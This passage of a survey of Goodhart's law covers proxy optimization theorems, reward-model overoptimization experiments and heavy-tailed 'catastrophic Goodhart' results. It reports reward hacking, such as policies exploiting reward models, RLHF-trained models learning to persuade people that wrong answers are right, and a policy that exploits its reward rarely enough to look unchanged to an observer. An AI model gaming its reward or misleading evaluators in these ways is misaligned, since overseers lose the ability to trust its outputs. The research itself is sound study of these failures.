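Armstrong then argues that people know more than this. Suppose a factory is supposed to make nails, and the proxy U is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. A powerful agent that maximizes U would turn all the metal it could get into straight pieces, few of which would be nails. The error X is the number of pieces minus the number of nails. If the error were reversed, V would be twice the number of pieces, minus the number of nails. Maximizing U would then work very well, but no factory owner has that goal. People worry about proxies because they believe harmful errors are more likely than their opposites.

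He proposes giving the agent that belief as a condition: maximizing U would leave V lower than some default policy would, such as doing nothing. This is true only if switching from the default to maximizing U increases the error by more than it increases U. The agent can then rule out every pattern of errors that fails this test. The remaining patterns no longer cancel out, so the agent will not simply maximize the proxy. A more powerful agent can raise U further, so the condition rules out more patterns for it.

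A commenter replied that the condition concerns only one policy. If X could be almost anything, the agent learns little about other policies by finding out that this one is bad, and it can switch to another that also has a very high U and is just as harmful. Another commenter asked where the agent would get its probabilities for X, since a programmer who could supply them would already know much about V that the proxy leaves out. Neither objection refutes the symmetry argument, but the proposed remedy requires much more information than the fact that proxies tend to fail.

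Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends some behaviour that looks like a failure. A robot can stand in a left or a right square, only one of which earns the reward, and it never finds out which. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the left square is the rewarded one, its best plan is to stay there all the time, despite the 40% chance of earning nothing. Over 100 turns, this plan earns 60 on average, and dividing the time equally earns 50. Anyone who finds the plan reckless probably knows something that the reward leaves out, such as that each extra rewarded turn is worth less than the last. If the value were the square root of the number of rewarded turns, dividing the time would be worth about 7.1 for certain, and staying on the left would be worth 6 on average.

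### Leaving something out of the proxy

Armstrong's factory owner fears that the agent will use up metal needed for nails. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this kind of competition for resources. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. V rises with every attribute. The proxy U depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A state is feasible only if a cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, is zero or less. V, U and C are continuous, and the AI gradually changes the world until U is as high as it can be.

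In one example of the model, a system recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they give the system only revenue and engagement quality to maximize.

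Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so that V is 16. The squares add up to 80, which is below the limit of 100, so the system can at first raise revenue and engagement without reducing the other two. Once the squares add up to 100, it can only raise them further by reducing diversity and well-being. U rises throughout, but V peaks at 20 when all four values are 5, then falls to 16 when diversity and well-being reach 1, and to about 14.1 when they reach zero.

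The model's simplest result is that every omitted attribute is at its minimum in any state where the optimization settles. Otherwise the AI could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher U. The argument doesn't depend on chance, noise or how the AI searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every number u, the set of states that are feasible according to C and have a V of at least u must be compact, which means that it contains its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. If the world changes far enough in any direction, either it becomes impossible or V falls below u. If this condition holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes V to u or below, for any u. They also prove the converse, that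 without compactness the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

An example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes the theorem easier to follow. A world has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). V is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a V of 6.64. If U is happiness alone and beauty can't fall below zero, the AI ends with x at 4.25, y at zero and V at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises by only 0.07, and V drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, V drops to about −96. Each further gain in happiness is tiny, but the AI takes it because beauty doesn't count in U.

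A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising and possibly misleading, because the cost function assumes that raising one attribute always uses up resources and never makes another easier to raise. In the real world, improving one thing people value often helps another. For example, if users who feel better also stay with a service longer, protecting their well-being also helps a system maximize revenue.

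The commenter slightly overstates the problem by claiming that the model makes positive-sum changes impossible. In the recommendation example, the system starts with unused resources, so V rises from 16 to about 19.5 before anything has to be sacrificed. But the objection does weaken the central result, because an AI that needs an omitted attribute to raise an included one will not push the omitted one to its minimum. The theorem therefore applies best when an AI has already used up the easy improvements, which is also when Yudkowsky expected the curse to be worst.

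The loss can be avoided in this model. If the AI can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen U is an equal gain in V. People can also change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the gain in V from raising it slightly, divided by the cost of doing so. If people keep resetting the proxy to the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best feasible state. In the recommendation example, it would stop when all four values were 5. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on V, and that people were using a proxy because they couldn't do that.

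### Neth's conditions

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for two reasons. It doesn't guarantee harm, because the minimum of an omitted attribute may not be low enough. In his example where beauty can't fall below zero, a world that starts with both attributes at 2 has a V of 4, and maximizing happiness raises V to 4.25. Compactness also excludes any V that has a lowest possible value. One could rescale V to lie between zero and one without changing which states are better. The AI would end up in the same bad state, but the theorem would no longer apply.

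He offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where V is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximizing U then can't lead to any of those states, because it pushes all the omitted attributes to their minimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. If this holds, maximizing U eventually leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. A world that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 meets this condition, because its V of 6 is higher than any V available once beauty is zero.

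Actual Balance is plausible for many things people value. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. If the significance of each paper fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. But the condition already assumes that losing an omitted attribute completely would be worse than the status quo. The remaining step, that optimization will eliminate the attribute, comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, so it depends on their assumption that attributes only compete with one another.

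Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximize a utility function. A function that captures everything they value is too complicated to write down, and any function narrow enough to write down is a proxy that will eventually fail. He thinks this affects cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism as well as AI. Stopping once things get worse may not work, because V may be hard to observe and the damage may come late. His results concern only the long run, and Neth notes that working out how far an optimizer can go before V starts to fall would require stronger assumptions about the path it takes.

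## Measuring overoptimization: the gold reward model experiment of 2022

Experiments can also measure how far an optimizer can go before the true value starts to fall. *Learning to summarize from human feedback (2020)* had already reported such a fall in language models trained on human preferences. As optimization continued, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, until the reward model "becomes anti-correlated with human preferences". But tracing the whole curve of true value against optimization takes a very large number of human judgements, because the effects are small and each point needs its own sample.

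In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of overoptimization by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose score they used as the true value V. The model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and had learned from human preferences in InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

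The researchers first had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and marked whichever answer the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model. The optimization did not use the gold scores, but the researchers could easily compute both U and V for any answer.

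They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

### Two laws

In both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

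R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises with d, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level at d = 4, which takes the best of about 24 million answers. If β were half as large, the gold reward would not peak until about 24 million answers, so a user drawing a few thousand would never reach the peak.

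The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This was a demanding test because, in the illustration, the gold reward at n = 1,000 is only 5% below its peak, which would be easy to mistake for a plateau, but at n = 60,000 it is a third below.

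The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had seen complete curves before they chose it. The formula also can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They tried versions without this flaw, but one predicted the later parts of the curves much worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

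Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. Under the reinforcement learning law, it still has about 61% of its maximum gain at that distance and returns to zero at e, or about 2.7, times the peak distance.

However, a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. Reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence, according to Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly affect both rewards. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

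### Larger proxies and more data

The gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β fell with size. These patterns let a developer estimate the peak for a proxy of a given size before training it.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Guessing gives an average prediction error of 0.693 on the usual logarithmic scale. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, with no gain in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and improved the gold reward substantially.

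Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. This peak rose linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The law implies steeply diminishing returns, since √log M grows by only 40% over this 500-fold range of M.

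For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so those results can't distinguish between the two. The square root fits the larger proxies slightly better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained 57% and 80% of the variation. The formula also fit reasonably well when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

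Aouad and colleagues also explain why the true value should rise with d at the start. Suppose the true values of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a general inequality about KL divergence limits the average gain G in true value from any optimization:

t × G ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit leads to

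G ≤ σ√(2 KL) = 1.41σd.

Even an optimizer with direct access to V could therefore gain at most linearly in d. The limited data also cap the gain. People have compared at most 2M different answers, and the optimizer has no information about the quality of the rest, so in this model its gain can't exceed a multiple of √log M however far it moves. These two limits account for the early rise and a later plateau, but they don't explain why the gold reward falls.

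### Why noise alone would not produce the fall

To find out what the fall implies, Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if the proxy were simply the true value plus independent noise. They assumed that V is normally distributed and that X is either normally distributed or never far from its mean. The expected true value of an answer with proxy score u is then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

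Here Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When V and X both average zero and have equal variance, the formula reduces to E[V | U] = U/2, as in Garrabrant's example. The formula is exact for normal noise and approximate for bounded noise, becoming more accurate as the bound shrinks. If X can't be large, V must be close to u, and over such a short range the normal curve is nearly a straight line. The curve is slightly higher on the side nearer the average, so V is probably a little below u, and the formula gives the size of the difference.

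The fraction at the end is always positive, so an answer with a higher proxy score always has a higher expected true value. Noise of this kind makes the optimizer's gains smaller than they look, but it can't turn them into losses. In the experiment, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward was still rising. Either the noise doesn't fit the assumptions, or something other than noise caused the fall.

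The illustrative law shows how large the missing part can be. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, its early slope is close to what Garrabrant's example gives when V and X each have a standard deviation of one. The two then separate:

| Number of answers, n | Distance, d | True value with normal noise only | True value under the illustrative law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.00 |
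| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 3.86 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise, the regressional type in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. They expect the β term to come mostly from the extremal type. As the policy moves away from where it started, it writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for them are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. On this view, β falls with proxy size because larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more reliably.

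Even with this kind of noise ruled out, it is a conjecture that unfamiliar answers cause the overoptimization, since the experiment didn't measure how familiar the answers were. Independent noise with heavy tails could also be the cause, because *Catastrophic Goodhart (2024)* extends the reassuring conclusion to a wide class of light-tailed errors but not to heavy-tailed ones. But independent errors can't make selection worse than a random choice. If best-of-n sampling takes the gold reward below its starting level, as the fitted law implies for large enough n, the errors must therefore depend on the quality of the answers.

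Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture more directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected the answers that a policy generated during reinforcement learning and classed an answer as unfamiliar if it contained any word or word fragment that, judging by the reward model's training data, should not occur at that point. They then paired each answer with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and a gold model scored the same one higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the pairs with familiar answers and 58.1% of the pairs with unfamiliar ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unfamiliar answers grew during training.

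Both findings fit the explanation, but they don't prove that unfamiliarity causes the whole fall, because answers from late in training may differ from earlier ones in other ways that make them hard to judge. The division of the curve into a noise term and an extremal term is also rougher than the formulas suggest. A reader of the forum summary, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao, posting there as leogao, replied that part of the regressional effect does separate neatly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

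### What the curves mean for Yudkowsky's argument

The paper's discussion builds on Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy and doesn't mention Goodhart's curse. The paper cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem but not the Arbital page. The only work by Yudkowsky it cites is a 2015 paper he co-wrote on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. The experiment therefore tests the same idea but wasn't designed to test Yudkowsky's version of it.

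The results support Yudkowsky's claim that a neutral search is enough to cause harm. The gold reward fell even though best-of-n sampling only ranks answers sampled from the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose.

They also show that the argument's central step, that a search for high U selects for high X, can't explain the fall by itself. The explanation also requires the claim that the search reaches regions where the proxy is especially bad. Arbital makes this claim too, describing the places of greatest divergence as those where value learning "worked poorly or ran into a snag". If Gao and colleagues are right about unfamiliar answers, these are answers that the training data didn't cover.

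Optimizing the proxy improved the true value for some distance, up to a peak. The results agree with Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between U and V grows with optimization, but they contradict any reading of the curse in which optimizing a proxy always lowers the true value. Yudkowsky's argument gives no way to predict where the peak will be, but the fitted laws do, at least for proxies similar to those already measured.

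### The gold model and the people behind it

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and in one example from the experiment it scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, the proxy chose a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

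A single question is weak evidence, since the clean curves appear only when the researchers average over many questions. But it shows that an answer can get a high gold reward without being good. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The experiment counts those shared mistakes as true value, so it could understate how wrong the proxy is. The gold model is also perfectly consistent, while two human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed on only about two thirds of comparisons.

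That project used human judges and also found that heavy optimization eventually went against their preferences, so the fall is not an artefact of the synthetic design, though the exact shape of the curve might be. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking results in one other environment, a question-answering system, but left it to later work to confirm the laws elsewhere.

The curves compare a proxy with the labels it learned from, so they don't measure the larger gap between labels and what people actually want. The two can differ because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao wrote in a forum summary that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right goal.

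*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* examines this second gap by distinguishing the reward used in training, the ratings people give, and whether an answer is correct. After training on human feedback, the language model became better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. A gold model trained to imitate these people would have rewarded the persuasive answers, so its score would have kept rising.

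### Reward models that write a verdict

By 2026, some developers were using generative reward models, language models that read two answers and write down which is better instead of giving each a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-model design to these. Its gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from readers' votes on short stories posted to Reddit. This judge labelled pairs of stories for proxy judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Each policy then wrote new pairs of stories, a proxy judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the winners.

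The researchers compared stages of the policy in pairwise contests and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. In one run, where the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from the proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, but the changes imply that the proxy judge would pick the later policy's story over the earlier one's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge only about 15%. The basic pattern of 2022 also appears when the proxy gives verdicts instead of scores.

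Larger judges again led to higher gold ratings. Among judges that output only a verdict, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, with ratings averaged over the best five stages of each run. This resembles the logarithmic trend in the earlier experiment, although it is based on only a few combinations of sizes. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy it was training.

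Gao and colleagues suggested, on weak evidence, that two reward models with equal accuracy on test data would withstand optimization equally well. The study by Raychev and colleagues changes that expectation. It compared judges that wrote only a verdict with judges that reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The policies trained with verdict-only judges also lost less from peak to finish, an average of 60 points against 130. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

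A fixed test set therefore isn't enough to show whether a judge will stay reliable, because the policy soon produces stories unlike those in the set. This fits the explanation that judges fail on unfamiliar answers, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned.

The study also doesn't test the 2022 formulas. Its records of KL divergence had been smoothed and processed in other ways that the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct, so they don't rely on the curves they had earlier fitted to those records. Some runs were still at or near their highest gold rating when training stopped, so it is unclear whether they would have declined later.

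The advantage of the verdict-only judges may also reflect the preferences of the gold judge, which also writes only verdicts and belongs to the same model family. A different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks and preferred the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is too close to half to settle the matter. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories at the peak of the gold rating opened with the same line.

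## Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors: when the true value stops rising

Yudkowsky left open the exact conditions under which the curse occurs. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, two AI safety researchers, quote the Arbital page on this question and offer a partial answer in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post of 9 May 2023. A comment on the Arbital page now refers to their result.

Their answer depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive s. Wealth, financial returns, and any quantity that follows a power law are heavy-tailed. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

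### Two theorems about independent errors

Thomas and Kwa assume that U = V + X, with V and X independent, and that the optimizer accepts any option whose U is at least some threshold t. Raising t means optimizing harder. The follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs.

The discouraging theorem has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors of this kind is huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
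- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows, so the selected options are eventually no better than options picked at random. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The encouraging theorem requires the error X to have a tail lighter than exponential, meaning that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. If the true value V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The theorem covers normal and bounded errors, which Gao and colleagues had already worked out.

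Suppose V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error X is always at least 1, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability x⁻³. The chance that V exceeds 10 is about 1 in 10²³, but the chance that X does is 1 in 1,000. Nearly every option with U above 10 therefore scores that high because of a large error. The table compares this power-law error with a normal error that has the same mean (1.5) and standard deviation (0.87).

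| Threshold t | Share of options with U ≥ t, power-law error | Average V of those options, power-law error | Average V, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 4.97 |
| 20 | 0.013% | 0.15 | 10.6 |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.76 with V and are about equally useful at a threshold of 3, so testing them with only mild selection would give no reason to prefer one to the other. With the power-law error, the average V peaks near a threshold of 3 and then declines towards zero. The expected V is about 1.4 for an option with a U of 3.5, but only 0.2 for one with a U of 20. Garrabrant's advice to still pick the option with the highest U therefore fails here too.

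The return to average happens because, with the power-law error, a good option is barely more likely than a mediocre one to pass a high threshold. At a threshold of 100, an option with a V of 0 needs an error above 100, and one with a V of 1 needs an error above 99. The better option is only (100/99)³ times as likely to pass, or about 3% more likely. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, it would be more than 10⁴⁰ times as likely.

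The proof of the discouraging theorem uses the same idea. Thomas and Kwa divide the values of V into four ranges. Very low values are too rare to matter. In a middle range that widens slowly as t grows, X's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of V. Above that range, V and X would both have to be moderately large to reach the threshold, which is less likely than one enormous error. In the highest range, V reaches the threshold with little contribution from X, which is too rare to matter because V has the lighter tail.

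The encouraging theorem has a shorter proof, which compares options whose V is below some level c with options whose V is above c + 1. The worse options need an error of more than t − c to pass, while the better ones need at most t − c − 1. As t grows, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1, so almost none of the selected options have a V below c, however high c is.

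If V has a much heavier tail than X, their roles swap, and selection pressure goes into raising V. An error whose tail is exactly exponential lies on the border between the two theorems. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analysed this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, with V spread evenly between 0 and 1. As optimization increases, the average V rises at first and then levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1.

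El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that a power-law error can turn the correlation between U and V negative among the selected options. With the x⁻³ tail and a threshold of 10, an option with a V of 0 needs an error above 10 to be selected. Such errors average 15, so its average U when selected is 15. An option with a V of 1 is selected more often because it needs an error above only 9, but such errors average 13.5, so its average U when selected is 14.5.

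El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from such cases that, as a rule of thumb, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between U and V. At a correlation of 0.99, the rule sets the minimum share at 14%, and lowering that minimum to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for some distributions. In the table's power-law example, it sets the minimum at 87%, but V keeps improving until only about the top 10% remain. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where V also follows a power law, the harm begins only when the optimizer keeps about one option in four million.

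### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

Developers who train a language model with a reward model don't usually set a threshold. They maximize

E[U] − λ × KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy and λ is the strength of the penalty. The purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy among answers that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this method in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024.

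Their main theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. For any target M and any positive ε, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. This policy behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an extreme reward.

The next table again uses the x⁻³ tail as an example. In each row, the policy gives extreme answers with the stated probability and otherwise copies the starting policy. The last column uses the limit σ√(2 KL) on how far any policy can move the average V, assuming that V is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

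| Chance of an extreme answer | Reward that it exceeds | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 15,000 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the proxy reward rises while the divergence falls. Extreme answers are rare under the starting policy, but with a heavy tail they aren't rare enough for the penalty to outweigh their reward. The average V hardly moves, because the average of a light-tailed V can't change much when the policy barely changes. Unlike the theorems about thresholds, this result doesn't require V and X to be independent. But if V is also heavy-tailed, its average isn't guaranteed to stay near its starting value and could fall without limit.

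*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the May 2024 forum post where the result first appeared, points out that an observer who sees only such a policy's answers could easily mistake it for the starting policy. Someone who read 1,000 answers from the policy in the last row would have a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

With light tails and independent errors, training with the penalty gives answers as good as if the developers had trained on V itself with the same λ. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/λ), which equals e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises V indefinitely. This result requires the average of e^(U/λ) to be finite. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every λ, so there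 is no best policy.

Training won't necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, and V may grow with them. The danger is greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. Kwa et al. consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. More severe exploitation uses more of the allowed divergence, so the policy must use less elsewhere. Once the reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces the reward much less than exploiting less often would. They expect V to end up near its starting level, but give only an informal argument for this.

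Penalties that rise more steeply when a rare answer becomes much more common, such as the chi-squared divergence, can close this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the reward for a related family of penalties, though for heavy tails lighter than any power law. Many guarantees for the ordinary penalty still exclude the problem by assumption. For example, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

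Developers can also limit the reward to a fixed range, which makes its errors light-tailed. This is harmless when extreme rewards are mistakes, but it creates a new error when extreme outcomes matter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that if a trading agent's rewards are cut off at some level, it may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

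Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They couldn't observe X directly, so they examined the distribution of U. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X, because a heavy-tailed X could produce a light-tailed U only if another heavy tail cancelled it.

Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments). Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could indicate a power law.

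The researchers looked for a power law with the Hill estimator, which calculates a tail's shape from how far the highest values lie above a cut-off. For a true power law, the estimate becomes stable as the cut-off moves, but for the chat model's texts it didn't. For the random tokens, it stayed near 0.20 at the highest scores, which would fit a tail of about x⁻⁵, but fluctuated at lower scores. Since nobody would use a generator of random tokens as a starting policy, the researchers gave more weight to the chat model's texts and concluded that Starling was probably light-tailed.

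Random samples seldom reach the far end of a tail, so they also ran an automated search for texts that Starling scores unusually highly. The texts it found had modest rewards, and the starting policy would almost never have written them. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Drawing about 1.7 million answers and keeping the best produces the same divergence. The search therefore found nothing like the theorem's enormous rewards at low KL divergence, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

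*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) observes that Kwa et al. neither fitted the standard distribution for values above a threshold nor checked that its estimated shape was stable. The shape parameter is zero for exponential-type tails and positive for heavy ones, and the standard error of its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of values used. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 values, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. Even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a shape of 0.1, which means a heavy tail that falls off as about x⁻¹⁰. Using more of the sample reduces this noise but includes values from outside the tail, a trade-off that *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes for the Hill estimator.

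Newer reward models also look light-tailed, as far as anyone has measured. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, gave to a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. The overall distributions were lopsided, often with several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve in all the examples. The answers that matter under heavy optimization are far rarer, around one in a million. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that standard extreme-value distributions fit real reward scores reasonably well, but that family includes both heavy and light tails.

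Rewards tied to outcomes in the world may be different. Agents that find a flaw in a physics simulator sometimes obtain values thousands of times larger than normal, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*. An agent that maximizes its expected wealth might accept a policy with a tiny chance of causing hyperinflation or hacking its bank account, because the resulting number would be so large.

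The measurements don't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold reward, since light-tailed errors independent of V would not cause it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on V, because the features of an answer that cause the reward model's mistakes may also make the answer worse. It mentions two alternatives: better searches would find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's models had heavy tails and the open ones don't. The dependence explanation is the most convincing, because the best-of-n law implies that the gold reward can fall below its starting level, and only dependent errors can cause that.

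### The dispute over independence

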